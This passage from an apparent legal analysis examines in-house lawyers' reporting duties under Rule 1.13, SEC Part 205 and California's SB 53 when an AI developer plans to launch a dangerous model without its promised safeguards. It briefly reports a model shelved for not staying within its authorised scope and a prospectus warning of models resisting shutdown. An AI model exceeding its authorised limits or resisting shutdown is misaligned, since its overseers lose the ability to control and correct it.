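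The judge rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost the privilege by keeping a poor log or by speaking publicly about its research. She ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or comparable misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its potential liability while related litigation was under way. She stressed in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact done so.

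Meta disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who called the discussions "routine, appropriate" and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". In January 2026 the judge refused to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the communications.

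Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for mandamus, an exceptional order that would have forced the judge to withdraw her rulings. The court refused on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The rulings stand, but the appeals court decided only that they were not plainly wrong enough to justify mandamus.

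Two California courts reached the opposite result on the same four documents. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reports the first decision, by a federal judge in the litigation over social media and young people's mental health. The Chamber of Commerce, which supported Meta in the District of Columbia case, says the federal judge had sworn statements from employees that the D.C. judge had declined to consider. The federal judge found no showing that Meta had destroyed the underlying research, since versions from before and after the advice still existed. Three days later, a state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

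The federal court made a similar distinction in May 2026 over a slide deck that Meta's in-house lawyers had urged staff to change. It kept the lawyers' messages privileged but ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Critics consider even this kind of advice a betrayal of professional ethics. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties* compares Meta's lawyers with those who helped tobacco companies suppress research, and accuses them of ordering the destruction of evidence of child exploitation. The District of Columbia order on the four documents, however, did not find that anyone had destroyed evidence.

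The California approach gives counsel a clearer test, because a court can check whether the original research survives. It does less for the people inside the company who needed to read that research. If lawyers remove a finding from a presentation before executives see it, the original may survive in an archive while the executives decide without it. Judge Williams's concern with "obfuscation" comes closer to addressing this problem, but the word is so vague that it could also cover ordinary advice about careful drafting.

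These rulings affect what a lawyer should do with the biology evaluation, although none of them decides when a lawyer must report up or involves a dangerous AI capability. She can ask the evaluators to correct an overstatement, explain the uncertainty or move a legal opinion into a separate message to counsel. She should keep the original and not alter the version going to senior officers in a way that hides the result. If she does hide it, she may be concealing from her client the matter that Rule 1.13 requires her to refer upward.

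She also should not assume that marking a memo "privileged" will keep it out of court. In October 2026, Meta agreed to let an independent special master review potentially thousands of documents it had withheld in the federal litigation. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*, reports that the judge had criticised the company's privilege claims and refused to let it recheck 170,000 documents with an AI tool. A lawyer who writes a short, accurate and dated note of what she learned and whom she told will have less to fear from such a review than one who assumed nobody would ever read her memo.

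## Harm: injury to the company and injury to the public

Under Rule 1.13(b), a lawyer who knows that a colleague intends to break the law must report it only if the violation is likely to cause "substantial injury to the organization". Harm to people outside the company counts only to the extent that it injures the company, however many people are hurt. Part 205 doesn't require likely injury to the company, but the violation must be material.

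In its *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* (2020), the Illinois State Bar Association considered an in-house lawyer at a private nonprofit who kept finding what looked like fraud against the government. The lawyer had told the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, and asked whether that was enough. The association called the standard for mandatory reporting high and treated likely injury to the organisation as a separate condition. It did not assume that defrauding the government would meet that condition, and said the answer would depend on the facts.

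### "Likely" and "substantial"

The model rules define "substantial" as a material matter of "clear and weighty importance" but set no dollar amount, so the same loss can be substantial for one company and not for another. A $10 million judgment could close a start-up but would have little effect on Alphabet. An injury can also be substantial when the company owes little money, for example if a court orders a developer to withdraw its only product.

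The model rules do not define "likely". In ordinary speech it usually means more probable than not, but lawyers sometimes use it for lower probabilities. As Matthews and Rossi reproduce it in *Sample Joint Representation Language for Engagement Letter*, the rule uses "likely" in paragraph (b), on reporting up, but "reasonably certain" in paragraph (c), on reporting out. "Likely" must therefore require less than reasonable certainty.

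The comment in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* suggests an even lower threshold. It says the lawyer must act when she knows that the organisation "may be" substantially injured by a violation, whereas the comments from the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the D.C. Bar and the Washington Courts use "is likely to be". North Carolina's rule itself also uses "likely", and a comment cannot change the rule, so a North Carolina lawyer probably does not have to report every violation that could conceivably hurt the company. She would still be taking a risk if she treated anything below 50% as unlikely.

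### How harm to strangers becomes injury to the company

Suppose the developer in the invented case releases its model without the promised safeguards, and someone uses it to make a biological weapon. The victims and their families could sue. The developer would argue that the attacker caused the deaths and could have found the same information elsewhere. But a court is more likely to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime if the company could foresee it, and this company has an evaluation in its files showing that novices did better with the model's help.

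Regulators could act whether or not the victims won. They could seek penalties or a court order restricting the model, and defending the case would take up executives' time for years. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows that a state may sue even when nobody has died. Customers could leave long before a verdict, since a hospital or bank that pays for a model by usage can move its work to a competitor.

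The company can also face criminal charges. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A conviction can lead to fines and the loss of government contracts. Early reporting can reduce this injury. Simon (2016) notes in *Duties to Organizational Clients* that the federal sentencing guidelines treat an effective compliance programme as a mitigating factor. Charges against the head of product himself matter under Rule 1.13(b) only to the extent that they would hurt the company.

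A danger to the public can become a cost to the company over several years, as it did at General Motors. Simon recounts that the company failed for nearly ten years to fix a life-threatening defect in some of its cars, largely because people inside the company did not share information. Its lawyers held some of the relevant facts because of pending lawsuits, but engineers investigating the problem didn't ask for those facts because they mistakenly believed that privilege barred them from access. In 2015, General Motors agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over the defect.

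If a violation costs a company money only when someone discovers it, a well-hidden violation may never injure the company. Simon criticises a widely used textbook by Bradley Wendel that appears to accept this conclusion. In the textbook's example, harm to the company is unlikely because discovery is unlikely, so the lawyer has neither a duty nor the discretion to report up under Rule 1.13.

The claim about discretion is hard to reconcile with the rule's comment, which lets a lawyer take important matters to the board even when she has no duty to. The claim about duty fits the text better, but it would perversely let a manager weaken the lawyer's duty to report him by hiding his conduct more carefully. It is also a poor basis for a decision at a large AI developer. SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments. Dozens of employees may also know which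 safeguards were missing on launch day, and a lawyer could not easily defend having assumed that all of them would stay silent.

### The broad and narrow readings

For dangerous models, the result depends on whether the harm requirement is read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, any violation that risks a catastrophe satisfies the rule, because a catastrophe would always ruin the developer. On the narrow reading, a remote catastrophe does not satisfy it, however large, because it is not "likely" to injure anyone.

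The broad reading rests on the doubtful premise that a mass-casualty attack would destroy the developer whose model was used. An attack might well destroy a company that sells only AI models, but Alphabet or Amazon would probably survive, and even a smaller developer might escape if nobody could prove that the attacker had used its model. More importantly, the rule requires the injury to be both likely and substantial, and the reading shows only that it would be substantial if it happened.

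Rule 1.13(b) applies only if the violation is "likely to result in" injury, and the severity of a catastrophe doesn't make it likely. A 1% chance of losing $300 billion is an expected loss of $3 billion, which any board would want to hear about, and securities law uses a similar calculation to decide whether an uncertain event is material. But using that calculation to meet the rule's test would make the word "likely" almost redundant. Under the comment, seriousness matters when the lawyer decides how to proceed under paragraph (b), and it may justify going straight to the board.

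The narrow reading is closer to the text, but it can lead a lawyer to consider only catastrophes. The rule covers any substantial injury the violation is likely to cause, including an investigation, a lawsuit or the loss of a major customer, even if the launch hurts nobody.

Suppose the head of product intends to release the model in breach of the company's framework. Assume, purely for illustration, that if a mass-casualty attack occurs, there is an 80% chance that investigators will trace it to the model and the company will suffer substantial injury. The breach could also become public and prove very costly without any attack. If the two routes to injury are independent, the overall chance is:

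1 − (1 − 0.8 × chance of an attack) × (1 − chance of a costly breach without one)

| Chance of mass casualties | Chance that the breach is very costly without an attack | Overall chance of substantial injury to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 10% | 39% |
| 40% | 60% | 73% |

A 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack adds less than one percentage point to the overall chance of injury, so whether the lawyer must report depends almost entirely on how likely the ordinary legal and commercial consequences are. If they are improbable, an 11% chance of injury is not "likely" in any normal sense. If they are probable, she must report even if the model turns out to be harmless.

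A 40% chance of mass casualties is harder to classify. No version of the rule discussed here sets a 50% threshold, but a lawyer who takes "likely" to mean more than half could conclude that she has no duty in the third row, where the overall chance is 39%. A disciplinary panel would be unlikely to accept that reading after an attack. She should treat 40% as likely, since the immediate result of being wrong is an unnecessary internal report. Her better defence under the model rule would be that she did not *know* injury was likely, because the 40% came from a single disputed evaluation. In California, that defence fails if she reasonably should have known.

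The lawyer should also ask how much of the danger the violation creates. If the promised safeguards would have reduced the chance of an attack from 40% to 2%, nearly all of the danger results from leaving them out. If they would have reduced it only to 38%, the company would face much the same risk after a lawful launch. That risk is a strong reason to tell the board, but most of it is not an injury that results from the violation.

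### Vermont's rule

Vermont has a second trigger that does not depend on injury to the company. In 2009 it adapted the American Bar Association's model to fit its own confidentiality rule, which requires a lawyer to disclose client information when she reasonably believes disclosure is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The confidentiality rule also requires disclosure of some client crimes and frauds that cause serious financial loss.

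Vermont's Rule 1.13(b) requires a lawyer to refer a matter upward if she knows that someone's action, or refusal to act, is reasonably certain to result in harm of that kind. According to the official notes, the duty arises "whether or not the threat is to the organization or a third party". It also applies when the law would not impute the conduct to the company.

This trigger doesn't require a violation of law. Suppose the executives in the invented case lawfully remove the biology rule from the framework, publish their reasons and prepare to launch. The lawyer would have no violation to report under the model rule, but in Vermont she would have to go to higher authority if she knew that deaths were reasonably certain and the launch related to her work.

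If there is no time for a referral, Vermont lets the lawyer skip it and make the disclosure that the confidentiality rule requires. The text also seems to let her skip a referral that is not feasible, or not necessary in the company's best interests. Read literally, the last exception could let the company's interests influence a decision about strangers' lives. However, the official notes mention that exception only for violations of law that injure the company, and they say the purpose is to put the public interest in preventing certain harms first, so a Vermont lawyer should not rely on the exception when people may die.

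"Reasonably certain" is a demanding test. A 1% chance of mass casualties does not meet it, and neither does a 40% chance in the everyday sense of the words. The comment to the model confidentiality rule reads the term more broadly, to include a "present and substantial threat" of later death or serious injury if the lawyer fails to act. If Vermont follows that approach, a well-supported 40% estimate could be enough.

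Vermont appears to be unusual, and few lawyers at AI developers are likely to hold a licence there. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations and the Maine Rules of Professional Conduct require both a violation and likely substantial injury to the organisation. Texas makes that injury a separately numbered condition, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*. Arizona, California, Illinois and North Carolina also require it.

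### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm to the public, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators lowered the first threshold, which an earlier California Assembly committee analysis gave as more than 100 people.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, but the harm does not have to be likely. A 1% chance of a biological attack that kills thousands could therefore qualify, even though the attack is too improbable to count as a likely injury under Rule 1.13(b).

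The two laws can also differ on which losses count. SB 53, as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), does not treat lost equity value as property damage. If a botched release cut a developer's market value by $100 billion and hurt nobody, the loss would not count towards the $1 billion threshold. Shareholders would bear most of it, but a developer that depended on selling new shares to fund its computing power would also suffer substantial injury. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so thirty separate poisonings that each injured three people would not reach the threshold of 50, although the resulting lawsuits could ruin the company.

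The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. Even the smallest developer covered by the penalty clause, with annual revenue just over $500 million, would bring in that amount in about 17 hours. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that one fine is not a substantial injury to the company.

She could not safely conclude that the violation would be harmless to the company. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that launches without safeguards and then misleads the public about it several times could face more than one penalty. But even a hundred maximum fines would total $100 million, which a company the size of Alphabet could afford. The more serious consequences lie outside the penalty clause, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, and victims or investors could use the developer's breach of its framework as evidence in their own lawsuits.

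The maximum fine is also weak evidence of how serious legislators thought a breach would be, because they set the same maximum for failing to publish a required document as for launching a model without promised safeguards. The actual fine depends on the severity of the breach. Counsel should estimate what the specific breach would cost the company, including any investigation and lost business. Omitting a model's supported languages from a transparency report would probably cost very little, but a launch that breaks the company's main promise about biological weapons could cost a great deal.

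SB 53 also gives some employees a way to report a danger to the public without showing injury to the company. Large developers must let staff whose jobs involve handling critical safety incidents report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An evaluator's concern about the biology result could therefore reach the board even if the product team's lawyer has no duty to take it there, though it might not arrive until after the launch.

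### Advice when no duty to report applies

Simon thinks the injury requirement is a mistake. He gives the example of a manager who commits large sums of the company's money against the board's explicit instructions. The spending is otherwise legal and might turn out well, so Rule 1.13(b) does not apply, yet the board would want to know. He believes the bar copied the requirement from the exceptions to confidentiality, which protect outsiders, and wrongly treated a report to the client's own board as a similar disclosure.

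He argues that these cases already fall under Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to keep clients informed and explain matters so that clients can make decisions, and which has no test of illegality or harm. He also cites *FDIC v. Clark*, a 1992 federal appeals decision under which a lawyer can be liable for failing to tell a corporate client's board about officers' wrongdoing. A lawyer who satisfies Rule 1.13 could therefore still lose a malpractice case.

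Simon partly concedes a weakness in the argument. If Rule 1.4 always required the lawyer to tell the board, Rule 1.13(b) would be superfluous. A company also receives information through its authorised managers, so explaining the biology result to the head of product will often satisfy Rule 1.4 if the launch is his decision. It will not be enough if he lacks authority over the launch or is hiding the result from the people who have that authority.

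Rule 2.1 gives the lawyer more freedom to speak. As quoted in *Steer Clear of Unethical Storms*, a presentation for in-house lawyers (Pallett-Vasquez, 2025), the rule requires independent judgment and candid advice. It allows but does not require a lawyer to refer to "moral, economic, social and political factors" relevant to the client's situation. The comment to the rule also permits a lawyer to offer unrequested advice when this appears to be in the client's interest.

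Suppose the lawyer concludes that a launch would be lawful, that the chance of mass casualties is 1% and that the company would probably suffer no serious consequences. She can still write to the head of product that a 1% chance of killing thousands of people is too high for a release that could wait six weeks, and that the people at risk have not agreed to that risk. If he dismisses the concern, she may take it to the chief legal officer or the board if she reasonably believes that it is important enough to raise there and that doing so is in the company's best interest.

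Her memo should separate her legal conclusion from her moral one. If she calls the launch "unacceptable" without explaining why, directors may think she has found a violation, or may dismiss a real legal warning as personal opinion. She should also say where the 1% estimate came from and how uncertain it is, since being a lawyer gives her no special authority on biology. If the directors understand the danger and lawfully decide to proceed, neither Rule 1.13 nor Rule 2.1 lets her overrule them.

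## Materiality

Under Part 205, a lawyer has to report a violation only if it is material. The SEC chose not to define "material", explaining in 2003 that the word already had a well-established meaning in securities law and that it intended the same meaning here. It cited two Supreme Court decisions, both about what shareholders need to know. A lawyer reviewing a model's biology evaluation therefore has to consider how much an investor would care about the results.

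### What investors would consider important

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The two companies then recommended that TSC's shareholders approve a sale of all TSC's assets to National. One shareholder complained that the companies' statement to shareholders left out important facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

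The court of appeals had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision on how to vote. The fact must have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, but it need not have changed the vote.

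What investors already know therefore affects whether a new fact is material. TSC's shareholders knew about National's 34% stake and its five directors, so the Court would not say that the chairman's other job was obviously important, and left the issue for trial. An AI developer whose prospectus warns that its models could help someone build a weapon has disclosed the general danger, but not that one model guided novices through 11 of 16 steps, or that the head of product means to launch that model without the promised safeguards. Courts have sometimes found a warning misleading when it described something that had already happened as only a possibility.

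### Events that may never happen

Much of what worries counsel at an AI developer is still only a possibility. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) shows how to judge whether such possibilities are material. Basic, which supplied the steel industry, discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering for about two years. During the talks, it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for heavy trading in its shares. After the merger was announced, shareholders who had already sold their shares sued. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the companies have agreed on price and structure.

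The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that the probability of the merger must be weighed against its magnitude for the company. It took this approach from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), an appeals case in which insiders at a mining company bought shares after it drilled an unusually rich core, well before anyone knew how much ore was in the ground. The appeals court considered that single core to be material. A striking result from a single evaluation is similar, since it may indicate a very dangerous capability that nobody has confirmed.

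The Court also agreed with Henry Friendly, an appeals judge, who had written that a small company's sale is the most important event in its life because it is "its death". News of such a sale can therefore be material early, even though most deals at that stage fail. A mass-casualty attack that would ruin a developer is comparable to such a sale. But *Basic* was about mergers, and the Court expressly left aside other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Applying the case to a dangerous model is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one given the test's origin.

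Basic's supporters had also argued that companies need to keep early talks secret. The Court answered that secrecy concerns whether a company must disclose a fact, not whether the fact is material. Similarly, an AI developer may have good reasons not to publish how its model helped novices with a pathogen, but those reasons do not make the result immaterial, and a report to the chief legal officer keeps the information inside the company.

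Lying about a trivial fact does not make it material. If a press release claims that 40 experts tested the model and the true number was 38, the statement is false, but few investors would care.

### Why no percentage settles the matter

Executives often want a numerical threshold for materiality, and accountants have long used 5% as a rule of thumb. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company that has overstated its net income by 4% and wants to treat the error as immaterial solely because it is below 5%. The SEC's staff accept the threshold as a first step in the analysis, but state that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A smaller error could be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, increases managers' bonuses, affects the company's compliance with regulation or conceals an unlawful transaction.

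Suppose a developer pays a foreign official a $2 million bribe to approve a data centre and records it as marketing. The sum would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but investors would want to know that its managers pay bribes and falsify the books.

The bulletin has less authority than the two Supreme Court decisions. It gives the staff's views rather than the Commission's and covers only errors in financial statements. A footnote leaves open whether events may be material for non-financial reasons. Counsel can cite the bulletin against an executive who argues that something is immaterial because it is under 5%, but the bulletin does not establish that a biology result is material.

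The U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) is closer to the problem of a dangerous model. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for 70% of its sales, according to the National Law Review. The company had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Investors sued in 2004 because Matrixx had not disclosed these reports, according to HBW Insight (2011), and the company replied that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected that defence because doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, and investors may do the same.

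But adverse event reports are not material merely because they exist. FDA Law Blog's *Adverse Event Reports Might or Might Not be Material Information to Investors* explains that "something more" is needed. That can come from the reports' "source, content, and context" (the Court, quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2011). The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not find that Matrixx had committed fraud.

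These factors also apply well to capability evaluations. An anonymous post claiming that a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent has a poor source and perhaps little content. A trial by the developer's own biology team has a much better source, even if it had only 20 participants and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The context would include how much of the company's revenue depends on the model and what executives have told investors about its safety. A manager who calls the trial immaterial solely because it was not statistically significant is making the argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *Matrixx*.

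### A 3% chance of losing $200 billion

Suppose the listed developer in the invented case is worth $800 billion. If it launches without the promised safeguards, counsel estimates a 3% chance that the breach will cost it $200 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and a court order to withdraw the model. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the amount:

0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion

$6 billion ÷ $800 billion = 0.75%

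Many investors would care about a 3% chance that the company loses a quarter of its value, even though the expected loss is only 0.75%. Someone with $80,000 in its shares has an expected loss of $600, but she faces a 3% chance of losing $20,000, and many investors would pay more than $600 to avoid that risk. The head of product could object that shares in a technology company often move by 0.75% in a day, so no sensible investor would care. This is a serious argument, but it relies on an average that will never occur, because the company will lose either nothing or a quarter of its value.

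*Basic* does not limit the analysis to multiplication either. Friendly reasoned that a very important event can be material even if it is improbable, and losing a quarter of the company's value is such an event. Investors may also reasonably doubt the company's other promises if its head of product will break its main safety promise in order to meet a launch date. That doubt could reduce the share price by far more than 0.75%, even if nobody misuses the model.

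Investors' existing expectations could weigh against materiality. If investors had read the prospectus and priced in a 2% chance of the same loss, the news would add only one percentage point, or $2 billion. On balance, the 3% risk is probably material, mainly because the company would create it by breaking a public promise. The same risk would be less clearly material if it came from a lawful launch that the company had described accurately.

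The 3% is the chance of a loss, which can be unlikely even when the violation is nearly certain. It affects only whether the violation is material, not whether the evidence of a violation is strong enough to report.

### Very small chances of very large losses

The method works tolerably well when the chance of harm is 3%, but becomes unreliable when the chance is tiny and the harm is enormous. For example, an attack might wipe out the developer's shareholders and also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else.

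| Estimated chance | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of the company's value | Expected damage to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $800 million | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| 0.001% | $8 million | 0.001% | $100 million |

A handful of evaluations cannot show whether the chance of such an attack is 0.1% or 0.001%, yet the expected loss differs by a factor of a hundred. For remote catastrophes, the result therefore mostly reflects a guess about the probability. At 3%, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two still gives a large expected loss.

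Shareholders' losses are also capped, ordinarily at the amount they have invested. If a disaster would ruin the company, the expected loss as a share of the company's value equals the probability of ruin. A disaster that kills a million people therefore counts for no more than an equally likely one that bankrupts the company without hurting anybody.

Counsel might try to fix this by including the public's losses in the calculation. But if she treats the end of civilisation as an infinite loss, any chance above zero becomes material, and she would have to report every violation that could conceivably contribute to it. The Supreme Court rejected the word "might" in *TSC* to avoid a similar result. For remote catastrophes, she would do better to stop multiplying probability by loss and consider what else the violation involves, such as a lie to a regulator, a broken promise or a flaw in the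 company's main product.

### Investors, violations and thresholds

In a launch meeting, people can easily confuse three questions: whether investors would care about a fact, whether a violation is material, and whether a capability crosses a threshold in the safety framework. The answers can differ, as these examples from a listed developer show.

| Situation | Would investors care? | Material violation? | Threshold crossed? |
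|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches the biology threshold and launches with every promised safeguard | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| The flagship launch slips by three months because the model ignores instructions | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| The chief financial officer invents $5 billion of revenue | Yes | Yes | No |
| A transparency report omits one of the model's supported languages | No | No, though it breaks SB 53 | No |
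| An executive launches without the promised biology safeguards | Probably | Probably | Yes |

Each developer sets its own capability thresholds and can revise them, so the same model may cross one developer's threshold but not another's. Developers usually base these thresholds on how much harm a model could do to the public. Investors care about a crossed threshold for other reasons, such as the months of extra security work it requires. Crossing a threshold is therefore good evidence that a fact is important, but it does not establish that a violation has occurred or that the violation is material.

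If an evaluator tells counsel that a result is "material", counsel should ask what the evaluator means. The evaluator may mean that the score is well outside the margin of error, which is not the meaning of the word in Part 205.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A safety finding can matter commercially even without any violation. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

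Anyone thinking of buying OpenAI shares that month would probably have wanted to know this, because a new flagship model brings in customers and a delay gives competitors time. The finding concerned whether the model respected limits, not how capable it was, so it did not necessarily cross any capability threshold. Shelving the model was not a violation either, and if anything made one less likely. Even if OpenAI had been an issuer, its lawyers would have had nothing to report under Part 205 on these facts alone.

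That would have changed if an executive had known about the test results and still told investors the release was on schedule. Counsel would then have had to decide when the results became material. *Basic* suggests looking for signs of serious interest at the top of the company, which in a merger include board resolutions and instructions to bankers. At an AI developer, comparable signs might be a meeting of senior executives about delaying the launch, or an order to stop marketing preparations. The results could have become material days or weeks before anyone made the final decision.

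Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for tighter rules on advanced AI and cited their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short of safety standards. These public statements become part of the total mix of information available to investors. Investors in Anthropic, which is now listed, may reasonably conclude that it holds back models that fail its tests. If it released one that had failed, the earlier statements could become a problem for its securities counsel.

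### "Similar material violation"

A breach of a state AI law can be important to investors and still fall outside Part 205 if it is not "similar" to a securities violation or a breach of fiduciary duty. The SEC took the word "similar", which is undefined, from section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

On a broad reading, any serious breach of US law qualifies if investors would care about it. This reading would suit a statute Congress passed to stop lawyers from ignoring misconduct, but it makes the word "similar" almost redundant, because "material" already excludes trivial breaches. On a narrower reading, which fits the text better, the breach must resemble the two kinds listed before it, so it must involve deceiving investors or betraying the company's trust. That would cover a false statement about catastrophic risk but might not cover a missed deadline for reporting an incident.

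If a launch breaks the safety framework, counsel may not need to show that SB 53 meets the "similar" requirement. Part 205 defines a breach of fiduciary duty to include the "approval of unlawful transactions". An officer who approves the launch knowing that it will violate SB 53 arguably does this, so the approval could itself be a breach of fiduciary duty. The officer could answer that releasing a model is not a "transaction", though the company will be selling access to it from the first day. An honest belief that the safeguards met the framework's requirements would be a stronger defence.

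The breach must still be material. The SEC expects counsel at a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind to consider whether misconduct is material to the parent. A sum of $200 billion is much less significant for a $4 trillion company than for an $800 billion one.

### "Materially false or misleading" in state AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use the word "materially" in their bans on false or misleading statements. A court might well start with the meaning it has in *TSC*, but that case was about shareholders, and these laws protect different people. SB 53 covers statements about catastrophic risk regardless of who reads them, and a resident near a laboratory may care about a detail that would not matter to any shareholder.

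New York's law gives a stronger reason to doubt that materiality depends only on what matters to investors. Pao and colleagues explain that developers will have to send the regulator confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months, and that these must not be materially false or misleading. Investors will never see those summaries, so it would make little sense to judge a mistake in them by its importance to investors. The better test is probably whether the mistake could affect what the regulator does.

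Suppose a developer tells New York that it tested a model on five dangerous pathogens when it tested only four, leaving out the most dangerous. The statement is probably materially false under the RAISE Act, because the regulator might have asked for more testing if it had known the truth. Counsel has to judge separately, from an investor's perspective, whether the falsehood is also a material violation under Part 205. A clerical error might not qualify, but if a manager invented the fifth test, investors would have good reason to worry that he had invented other things too.

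Pao and colleagues advise companies to send all their statements about AI through one review process but to apply each legal test separately. In their example, a transparency report covers incident reporting for one family of models, and the chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting across "all" the AI systems its customers build. The chief executive's claim may be inaccurate even though the report is accurate. Investors who lost money after an incident could also use Connecticut's quarterly summaries of internal reports to argue that the directors and officers knew the company's public account of its risks was false.

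Courts already treat some claims about AI as important enough to support a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a case against GigaCloud, a company whose offering documents advertised logistics tools that used AI. The court let investors pursue claims over those statements because they alleged that the company did not use AI as it had said. GigaCloud allegedly exaggerated what its technology could do, but a developer can also mislead investors by concealing a dangerous capability.

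### Whether an investor's test suits a public danger

The case for the investor test starts with the purpose of Part 205, which the SEC wrote to protect investors in public companies, while other laws protect the public. Lawyers also have fifty years of decisions on what investors consider important. They have no special training in judging whether a launch is too dangerous for society, and two careful lawyers could easily reach opposite answers. The interests of investors and the public overlap a good deal, since a massacre traced to a developer's model would reduce the value of its shares.

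Critics can reply that the overlap between investors' interests and the public's disappears where the public most needs protection. If nobody can trace an attack to the model, the company may lose nothing. If the launch is profitable and the danger remote, a shareholder might prefer that the company take the risk. The test also becomes harder to meet as companies grow, so a violation that would be material at a start-up may not be material at the largest developers, which may have the most powerful models. An investor who owns shares in every large company would suffer if an attack damaged the whole economy, but under the securities cases, materiality depends on what matters to someone trading or voting *this* company's shares.

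Companies' disclosures to investors show how awkwardly the concept of materiality can fit catastrophic AI risks. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, Ervine (2026) asked, half-seriously, whether AI developers going public would have to warn that their products might destroy humanity, and noted that nobody would be left to sue. When she searched existing filings, she found companies acknowledging that AI might have broad effects on society and then explaining that this could harm their reputation. Later that year, Anthropic's prospectus warned more directly about models resisting shutdown, but it too had to present such risks as risks to an investment.

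The defenders are right about most violations a lawyer will meet, though the critics are right about remote catastrophes. In the hypothetical case, a deliberate breach of the company's main safety promise is probably material on either view. The disagreement matters more for a lawyer at a very large company who finds a violation that adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. She may correctly conclude that investors would not care and that Part 205 does not require a report. She can still take the matter to the board under Rule 1.13 if she reasonably believes it is important enough, and a risk of that size surely is.

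## Concerns that arise outside the product team

An in-house lawyer may learn about a dangerous model while doing unrelated work. Her duty to report up under Rule 1.13(b) then depends partly on her job, because the rule covers only conduct "in a matter related to the representation". Part 205 has no such limit. Officers of a Delaware company also owe the company a separate duty, which can extend beyond their own departments.

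### "In a matter related to the representation"

The model rules do not define this phrase. A lawyer's representation is the legal work she does for the client. An outside firm usually describes that work in an engagement letter, but in-house lawyers rarely have one. They must infer the scope of their representation from their job descriptions, their assignments and the questions colleagues bring them.

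The comment to Maryland's version, *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.13*, explains that for disclosure outside the company, the violation need not have involved the lawyer's services, but the matter must relate to her representation. The same reading probably applies to paragraph (b). If so, the product team's lawyer in the invented case cannot avoid the duty by showing that nobody used her advice to plan the launch. She was reviewing that launch, so the matter relates to her work.

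It is harder to say how distant a matter can be and still be related. On a broad reading, an in-house lawyer represents the company in general, so any violation by a colleague is related to her representation. The wording gives this reading some support, since "related to" is looser than "part of". But under this reading the phrase would exclude almost nothing for in-house lawyers, and a tax lawyer could face discipline over the launch of a biology product she had only heard about.

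On a narrower reading, the conduct must bear on the lawyer's work. One practical test, which does not appear in the rule, is whether knowing about the conduct would change her advice in her own matters. A trademark lawyer who has approved a model's name would give the same advice whether or not the model's safeguards were ready. A lawyer negotiating the model's sale to a hospital would advise differently if they were not, because the contract may promise that the company complies with the law.

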